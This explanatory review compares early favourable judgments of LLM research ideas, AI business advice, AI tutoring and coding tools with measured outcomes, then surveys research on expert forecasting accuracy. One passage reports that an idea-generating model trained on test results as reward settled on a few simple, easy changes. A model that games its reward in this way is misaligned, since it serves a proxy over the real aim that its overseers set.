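Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, and the difference held up in three separate analyses. The AI's ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13) and overall (4.85 against 4.68), but those differences could be due to chance.

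The human ideas may not have been hard to beat. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The scores also looked like an unreliable guide to how a project would go. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

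### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. Each researcher named the topics they preferred and received a random idea within those topics, without learning its source. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, reviewed the papers and code.

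The table shows the average scores before and after. "Effectiveness" was a prediction in the first round, but in the second, reviewers judged whether the method had beaten existing ones.

| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
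| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas' final scores were higher on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of these differences was statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse.

Neither group produced impressive research. Both groups' average overall scores were below 4, which on the reviewers' form meant that a major AI conference should reject the paper.

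The drop doesn't seem to come from careless work on the AI's ideas. The people who carried out those ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 against 113), but reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average score and thought both groups had kept about equally close to the original idea.

### Why the later reviewers were less impressed

Many of the first reviewers had scored the ideas on the assumption that they would work. One wrote of an AI-generated idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," and added that the method might well prove useless. Such a score measures how good the idea would be if it worked, but not how likely it is to work.

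Almost all the later reviewers considered the measured results. One gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than telling the model to be empathetic. The later reviewers also noticed faults that had little to do with the results, such as unsuitable measurements, missing comparisons with well-known methods and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have spotted some of these faults in the proposal, but the first reviewers rarely mentioned them.

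Some of the AI's proposals were too ambitious to carry out in three months. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which was a major reason reviewers had found it exciting. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM as the rater instead, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for that. Six of the AI's ideas, and none of the human ones, lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without those six and still found a significantly larger drop for the AI's ideas, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the difference.

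### Did the early scores predict anything?

Among both the AI's ideas and the human ones, the proposals that reviewers rated highest did not clearly become the highest-rated papers. The correlation between the overall scores of the proposals and those of the resulting papers was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For effectiveness scores, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02, respectively. The strongest correlation was −0.32, for the excitement of the AI's ideas, so the AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting.

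These figures are very uncertain because there are so few projects. The 95% interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, and the one around 0.16 from about −0.32 to 0.57. Noise in both sets of scores also weakens the correlation. But someone choosing which project to fund has only the noisy scores, and there is no sign that those scores would have helped much.

The drop in the AI ideas' scores is probably somewhat exaggerated. By chance, the AI ideas that people carried out had scored higher for expected effectiveness than AI ideas as a whole (6.00 against 5.48), while the human ideas they carried out had scored lower than human ideas as a whole (4.83 against 5.10). If some of that was luck in the first round of reviews, that luck would not have carried over to the second. Measured from the averages for all the ideas, the AI ideas lost about 1.0 point relative to the human ones rather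 than 1.8, which is still enough to erase their lead.

The results may not apply to other research or other models. All the ideas were prompting methods, which Si and colleagues chose because people could test them cheaply within a few months. The model that wrote the AI's ideas dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones. The final scores were also expert ratings, though the raters had seen the experimental results. The effectiveness score comes closest to a measured outcome because raters judged whether the method had beaten its competitors, whereas excitement is still just as much a matter of taste after an experiment.

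### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used test results instead of ratings as the measure. They took pairs of competing methods from papers at major AI conferences and asked which method in each pair had performed better.

Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's results, because differences in setup can distort comparisons between papers. The winner was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and removed the results from the descriptions of the methods. Trained students checked the 1,585 pairs in the final test. Each pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

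Experts judged 45 pairs of research ideas from five popular NLP topics, with five experts recruited for each topic. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and able to look up earlier papers, was right for 29 (64.4%).

The model beat the experts by seven pairs, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. They also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. The model did worse on them than on the whole test set, where it was right 77% of the time, and the experts might also have done better on the full set. Choosing the best expert on each topic would have raised the human score to 60%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers used the same 45 pairs to identify the best experts.

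The task also left out much of what makes experts useful. Nearly every method in a published paper seemed worth testing to somebody, so these pairs contained few hopeless ones. Experts may be good at rejecting those even if they can't tell which of two respectable methods will win. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair.

The researchers then tested their system on 33 comparisons from the Stanford projects, each between a new idea and the method it was meant to improve on. None of these results had been public. The system was right about 21 of the 33 comparisons (63.6%), which is promising, but the sample is too small to rule out guessing.

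### When 50% is better than chance

Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%, and Wen and colleagues concluded that they did no better than random guessing. The scoring method makes that conclusion doubtful. LLMs often favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. Under this rule, the score of a model with no insight depends on how it guesses.

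| How a model with no insight answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Always picks the idea listed first | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% |
| Guesses, but sticks to the same idea in both orders | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before the extra training. If it answered, say, 70% of the pairs consistently, it must have been right on nearly three-quarters of those. Training may therefore have raised its score partly by making its answers more consistent. The experts answered each pair only once, so chance level for them was 50%, and the stricter scoring can't explain why the trained model beat them.

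Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, report that random guessing scores 25% under the same rule. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a benchmark. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on most of these pairs, picked the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. One of their models scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected.

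Training helped less outside the field the models had trained on. On recent leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the trained versions of the small model scored between 29% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Some of what the models learned also seems superficial. One of them began justifying its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

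### Newer models and measured results

Later studies confirm that models can predict some results without special training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models picked the better of two machine-learning solutions 58.8% and 61.5% of the time over 18,438 comparisons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The best models of late 2026 seem to be considerably better at this. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict each change's effect on the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results (R² of 0.49). The researchers estimate that picking its top-ranked idea would capture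 about 70% of the gain from the best available idea.

These figures probably overstate how well it would choose among serious proposals. The researchers had asked that half of the changes make the program worse, so that the results would be spread evenly. A change meant to do harm may be easier to recognize than a promising idea that fails. All five models also underestimated how large the effects would be.

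Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of experiments correctly 14% to 26% of the time, and human specialists about 20%. But the specialists were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered impossible to predict. The models' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. An expert's rating may therefore be much more useful if the expert also states how confident they are.

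#### Choosing which experiments to run

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared the results that 24 human experts and 20 models achieved on eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer did all the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's o1, an older model, was 0.07 times as efficient as the experts.

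Participants in these tasks could see from a quick, reliable score whether they were making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Like the human experts, the models mostly combined or adjusted published methods. None of the 540 solutions the researchers classified contained a new invention. The study is strong evidence that models can now improve a result by trial and error at least as well as experts, but it doesn't test whether models can choose a worthwhile problem.

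In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent NLP papers, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, predicted the results and ranked the proposals. Kanke then had other AI agents attempt all 415, including the ones ranked last, because a study that runs only the favorites can't show whether the rejected ideas would have done better.

AI reviewers judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the reviewers' favorites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that these choices were better than the experiment each model wrote first. So the models had many good ideas but only a limited ability to tell which were best. This is weaker evidence than a measured result because the value of each experiment was again a rating, this time by AI.

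#### Testing everything

If neither experts nor models can reliably pick the best ideas, researchers can test large numbers of them automatically. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turned hundreds of LLM-written ideas into code, ran them and showed the results to the LLM before it proposed the next batch. When the task was to train a small model to solve math problems, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution from a Stanford graduate class (68.8%). On another task, the best idea cut a language model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

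The researchers also trained a model to propose ideas, using the test results as the reward. Its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on a few simple changes that were easy to carry out. This is a serious weakness in research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many passable ones.

Testing every idea is practical only when experiments are cheap, and good ideas can be very rare. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a system called DeepScientist that generated about 5,000 ideas, 21 of which led to real advances. Suppose a reviewer approved 80% of the 21 good ideas and only 20% of the rest. That would be far better judgment than the Stanford reviewers showed, yet the approved list would contain about 17 good ideas and 996 others. Testing only the approved ideas would avoid about four-fifths of the experiments and miss four good ideas, but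 each approved idea would still have less than a 2% chance of success.

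## Do favourable judgments hold up in business, teaching and software?

In business, teaching and software, favourable judgments of an AI's help tend to come from its users, the researchers who built it, or promising early scores. Researchers seldom ask a panel of experts to rate the help before measuring its results. The table shows where each judgment came from and how it compared with later evidence.

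| AI help | Source of the favorable judgment | Later evidence | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice in Kenya | The researchers (they report no expert rating) | Revenue and profit | Not on average, and weaker firms did worse |
| Math tutoring in Britain | Tutors who checked every message | Answers on the next topic | Probably |
| Math chatbots in Turkey | Scores on practice problems | Exam scores | No |
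| Coding tools in early 2025 | Developers and outside experts | Time per task | No |
| Code written by AI | Automated tests | Maintainers' judgment | Often not, because the maintainers were stricter |

### An AI mentor for small firms

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The others received a business training guide, but almost none of them mentioned it when they later described changes to their business. The researchers asked everyone about revenue and profit three times before the advice began and four times in the two months afterward.

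On average, the AI made no clear difference to business performance. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues report average monthly profit afterward of 25,987 Kenyan shillings with the AI and 25,699 without it. On an index combining revenue and profit, the AI group scored 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval −0.06 to 0.16). Trials of AI on narrower tasks, such as business writing, have found gains of up to 0.40 standard deviations. The Kenyan result rules out an average gain that large, but not a modest one.

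The average combines different results for stronger and weaker firms. Among firms that had performed above the median before the trial, the AI raised performance by about 15%. Among the rest, it lowered performance by about 8%, or nearly 10% in the final version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The harm is better established than the benefit, because the interval for the weaker firms is entirely below zero (−0.15 to −0.03 standard deviations), while the one for the stronger firms just includes it (−0.02 to 0.38). The researchers planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the two groups remained significant after they corrected for also comparing owners by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT.

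#### Would experts have seen this coming?

Otis and colleagues don't report having experts rate the advice. While building the assistant, they asked Kenyan business owners whether its answers were clear, relevant and practical, and adjusted it accordingly. During the trial, they also asked owners in both groups about the quality and relevance of the advice they got from all sources, and the two groups' answers did not clearly differ. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers describe the AI as capable of producing high-quality suggestions.

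A panel would probably have given the two groups' advice similar scores, because the advice itself differed so little. Stronger and weaker owners asked about the same topics and sent similar numbers of messages. The researchers trained a program to tell from the AI's answers whether the owner who received them was stronger or weaker. It was right 48% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group.

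Weaker and stronger owners used the suggestions differently. When describing changes to their business, 41% of weaker owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with it. Stronger owners more often described something specific to their situation. One found a backup source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

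This explanation is plausible but less certain than the split. The researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and they didn't randomly assign anyone to cut prices, so they can't show that discounts caused the losses. If the explanation is right, even a perfect rating of the text would have missed the problem. Offering a discount can help a shop with high margins and few customers but hurt one that barely covers its costs. A rater would need to know which shop was getting the advice and which of the about two dozen suggestions its owner would pick.

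#### Newer trials

A more recent trial had a positive result, but it assessed business plans rather than how businesses performed. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who had practiced with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for students who hadn't. The comparison included 52 students, only 16 of whom hadn't used the tool, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The higher scores may reflect real skill, but a business plan is a proposal, like the research ideas in the Stanford studies, and the scores those ideas received as proposals did little to predict how the projects turned out.

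*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial closer to the Kenyan one. The researchers randomly assigned entrepreneurs in Kampala to have access to an AI mentor or not, and planned several rounds of surveys on business practices and performance. The June 2026 registration describes the design but not the results.

### Tutors who checked every message

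The best evidence that expert judgments agree with measured outcomes comes from British math lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong on Eedi's website, LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching, drafted messages meant to lead the pupil to the mistake without giving away the answer. Each draft went to one of 17 experienced tutors, who edited it until they would have been happy to send it themselves.

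The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no changes or with changes of only one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

The trial first randomly assigned pupils either to tutoring or to hints that Eedi had written in advance. It then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The screen looked the same in both kinds of session.

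| Share of pupils' answers that were successful | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the same topic, including the second attempt | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's pupils did 5.5 percentage points better than those taught by human tutors alone, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. LearnLM therefore probably taught pupils more than tutors working alone did, but this is not established. The evidence that it beat the written hints is much stronger.

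The tutors liked the messages, and the pupils who received them did well. But the tutors rewrote about a quarter of the drafts, so the trial measured the effect of LearnLM's messages with the tutors' improvements. The most common reason for an edit, in 44% of cases, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Without these edits, the pupils might have learned less. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the human tutor's level of involvement seems to be a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works.

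The trial also measured an early outcome, whether pupils got the next topic's first question right. That is better evidence of learning than correcting a mistake with a tutor's help, but much weaker evidence than an exam result months later. Because pupils switched between the two kinds of tutoring, the trial couldn't show how a term with LearnLM would affect their learning.

### Practice scores that misled

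The gap between performance with help and performance later was much larger in a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues that became a journal article in 2025, compared three ways of practicing math. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers. The third used only traditional resources such as textbooks.

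KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group but scored 17% lower on the test afterward, which they took without the AI. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better on the test than the textbook group.

The practice scores were objective measurements, not opinions, but they measured what a student and a chatbot could do together. A school that judged the tools by these scores would have chosen GPT Tutor and expected a large gain in learning. It would also have ranked GPT Base above textbooks, although GPT Base was the only one of the three that harmed learning.

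Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, cites a randomized trial in which students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had not.

#### When the teacher has the AI

Giving the AI to teachers doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a trial by Alp Sungu and colleagues with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks in 2025, randomly selected teachers had an AI assistant, which they used mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students' average exam results didn't change, but the students found lessons less interesting and enjoyable. Where a teacher's students had lower marks to begin with, their exam scores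 fell.

This resembles the split among Kenyan firms. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged, but the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial doesn't show what teaching without AI would have been like.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review from earlier in 2026, was more positive about AI for teachers. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that teachers who prepared lessons with AI spent less time planning, with no loss of lesson quality. This and the less positive finding could both be true, because a lesson plan can be as good as before on paper and still hold students' attention less well when the teacher delivering it didn't write it.

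#### How much evidence is there?

The evidence on schools is growing quickly but still thin. The November update to the Stanford review, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 papers that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that the 52 came from a collection of 1,686 papers. In general, students learned more when the AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

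*The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a new review found deep flaws in several recent meta-analyses that rate AI in education highly. Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, which is little help if those studies measured what students could do while they still had the AI.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In software, developers misjudged how much AI helped them, even after they had used it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research group METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they already knew well. They could use AI only on a randomly chosen set of the tasks. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts also forecast a speed-up, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

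For every 100 minutes a task would have taken without AI, developers in METR's study expected to take 76 minutes with it, but they took 119. Afterward, they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%, to 80 minutes. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR's researchers attributed the slowdown partly to the time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

Experience didn't correct the developers' mistake, probably because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who has just finished a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Doctors can have the same difficulty. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write up patients' visits. In that study, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but the researchers detected no relation between what a physician thought and the measured change in time.

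But people don't always overrate the help. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, programmers who had it finished a standard task 55.8% faster than those who didn't (interval 21% to 89%). According to Lobentanzer, they thought the gain was about 35%. That task was small and self-contained, whereas METR's developers worked on large projects where they already knew a great deal that the AI didn't.

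METR's trial is also a poor guide to current tools, which are far more capable than those of early 2025. In early 2026, METR reported that AI was probably speeding developers up. It couldn't reliably measure the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI, and those who refused may have been the ones who gained most from it.

### More code, but how much more software?

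Companies often measure how much AI helps developers by counting code instead of timing tasks. A common measure is the number of pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared program. In field experiments cited by Lobentanzer, developers with Copilot completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture, though the estimates were imprecise.

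Somebody has to review a pull request, fix any faults, combine it with other changes and release the result before people can use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A manager who looked only at coding activity would think that AI had nearly tripled some developers' output.

Time spent checking code may account for some of the missing gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. Individual developers were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These figures fit the gap between coding activity and releases, but they come from monitoring rather than a randomized trial, so other changes at the companies could explain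 part of the increase.

#### Experts who were stricter than the test

A comparison by METR suggests that an expert's opinion is sometimes better evidence than a measurement. Researchers usually score AI coding systems with automated tests, which run the new code and check that it does what it should. METR also asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to judge code that AI had written. Much of the code that passed the tests wasn't good enough for the maintainers to accept.

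The tests were accurate about what they covered, but a test checks only the behavior that somebody thought to test. Code can pass and still be hard to read, lack documentation or duplicate something already in the project, all of which slow later work. It can also be insecure. Lobentanzer cites an analysis that flagged security problems in 32.8% of the Python snippets that Copilot generated.

The maintainers were closer to the outcome that matters, which is whether the project is better off with the code in it. But their verdict was also partly a prediction of how much trouble the code would cause later. To check that prediction, a project would have to accept some code its maintainers wanted to reject, then count the bugs and the hours spent fixing them.

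## When are experts good at predicting results?

Experts who rate advice before anyone follows it are making a prediction, as are maintainers who reject working code. Psychologists have compared such predictions with results since the 1950s. The experts' accuracy depends largely on what they are predicting and whether they have had a chance to learn from past results.

### Clinicians against formulas

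In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general.

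A much larger review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), supports a milder version of this conclusion. It combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference.

Part of the clinicians' problem was inconsistency. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula from estimates of how much weight that person gave to each of 11 test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own weights, but applied them the same way every time.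 This consistency is also a reason to use rubrics.

### A regular environment and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but agreed that it can be trusted under two conditions. The signs an expert can see must be reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have learned those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

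Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The signs recur from baby to baby, and the tests soon show whether the nurse was right. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, so a rubric based on textbooks would have left them out.

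Kahneman's own work selecting officers for the Israeli army did not meet these conditions. He assessed candidates from field tests and an interview, and felt sure he could tell how each would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Feedback didn't help, probably because what he saw in the tests had so little connection with how people performed later.

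Feedback can also be prompt and clear but concern the wrong thing. Doctors who prescribed drugs such as flecainide to patients who had had a heart attack could see on a heart tracing that the irregular beats had gone. They had little chance of noticing that the drugs killed people. At the death rates in the CAST trial, a doctor with 30 such patients would expect about one death in ten months without the drugs and about two with them. Years of experience could therefore have made doctors more confident in a harmful treatment.

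### Forecasting experiments before the results are known

Researchers can test experts more strictly by asking them to predict an experiment whose results they haven't seen. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, used an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Their incentives ranged from extra pay to comparisons with other workers. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three incentives and asked them to predict the other 15.

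DellaVigna and Pope found that the average of the academics' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging just five experts' forecasts greatly improved accuracy. Professors with more citations, a higher rank or experience with the topic were no more accurate than others.

The experts more accurately predicted how many points people would score than students and online workers did, but the students and online workers were just as good at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. In each group, a typical individual's forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Averaging the forecasts raised the correlation to 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers.

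Ranking effects and estimating their size are different skills. Suppose three programs raise gym attendance by 1%, 2% and 3%. Someone who predicts 10%, 20% and 30% has the order right but overestimates every effect tenfold. A prediction of zero for all three would be closer to each result but would give no basis for choosing between the programs.

#### Experts tend to expect too much

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalyzed 640 behavioral scientists' forecasts from five studies, including the key-pressing experiment. Three of the studies concerned "nudges", small prompts such as reminders that encourage people to do something without forcing them.

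| What experts predicted | Average prediction | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week, 53 programs | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people, 22 text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Gain in the desired behavior, 126 trials of nudges | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Key-pressing points lost if pay comes two weeks late | 71 | 25 |
| Average chance that a psychology finding will replicate | 54% | 32% |

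In all three nudge studies, always predicting no effect gave smaller errors than the experts' predictions. In the key-pressing experiment, economists did no better than linear interpolation between the three results they had seen, which takes no account of psychology. Psychologists predicting replications would have done better to give every study a 50% chance of replicating.

These results are compatible with the high correlation that DellaVigna and Pope found. Bowen scored experts individually, so their random errors counted against them, whereas averaging forecasts removes most of those errors. Bowen also points out that researchers tend to run experiments when the answer isn't obvious, so the tasks may have been unusually hard.

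#### The gym study

The gym figures come from an experiment with some 61,000 members of an American gym chain. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared dozens of four-week programs and found that 45% of them significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best program offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. According to *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (Shaywitz, 2022), the researchers reported that outside forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic" and had "no robust correlations" with the measured effects.

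The overestimate is convincing, but the apparent failure to rank the programs is less convincing. Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that each forecaster saw only three programs, and that each program had forecasts from only five behavioral practitioners, nine public health academics and 17 laypeople. With about 1,000 participants per program, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.32 visits a week, and even the best program added only 0.40. Noise in both the forecasts and the results would have hidden much of any real ability to rank the programs.

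The later study of flu vaccination messages was a better test because forecasters predicted the results of all 22 messages. Collins reports that laypeople's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6, while those of the scientists who designed the messages had no correlation. Neither group picked the best message. Collins also writes that the scientists underestimated the average benefit by about a quarter, but according to Bowen's figures they overestimated it. Because these accounts conflict, the study is weak evidence that experts are generally too optimistic.

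*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the results quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in a field were no more accurate than academics from outside it. Greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

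The finding about confidence seems to conflict with *SciPredict*, in which scientists were far more accurate on the questions they considered predictable. Both findings could be true if people can judge how hard a question is but not how good they are compared with other forecasters.

### Political forecasts and what improves them

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political and economic experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts' forecasts were little more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than simple extrapolations from past data. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one theory. Political events fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly because each crisis is different and the outcome may take years to appear.

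Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which asked thousands of volunteers precise questions about world events and scored their answers. Training in probability, working in teams and grouping the most accurate people together all improved the forecasts. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year.

Similarly, DellaVigna and Pope found that credentials didn't predict who would forecast well, but accuracy on some questions predicted accuracy on the others. The top fifth of students, chosen by a formula based mainly on their accuracy on other questions, were 15% more accurate than the academic experts.

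It is less certain that ordinary professional experience has the same effect. In the nudge trials, experts who had run more than five trials overestimated the benefit by 1.4 percentage points less than those who had run none. Bowen found that this difference could be due to chance, and even the most experienced group overestimated the benefit.

### How AI forecasts compare

LLMs already outperformed specialists on one narrow test in 2024. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested both on pairs of summaries of recent studies, one real and one altered to give a substantially different result. LLMs picked the real version about 81% of the time and neuroscientists about 63%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the gap was smaller when GPT-4, rather than neuroscientists,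 had written the altered versions, though the LLMs were still clearly better. Choosing between two summaries is also easier than predicting how large an effect will be.

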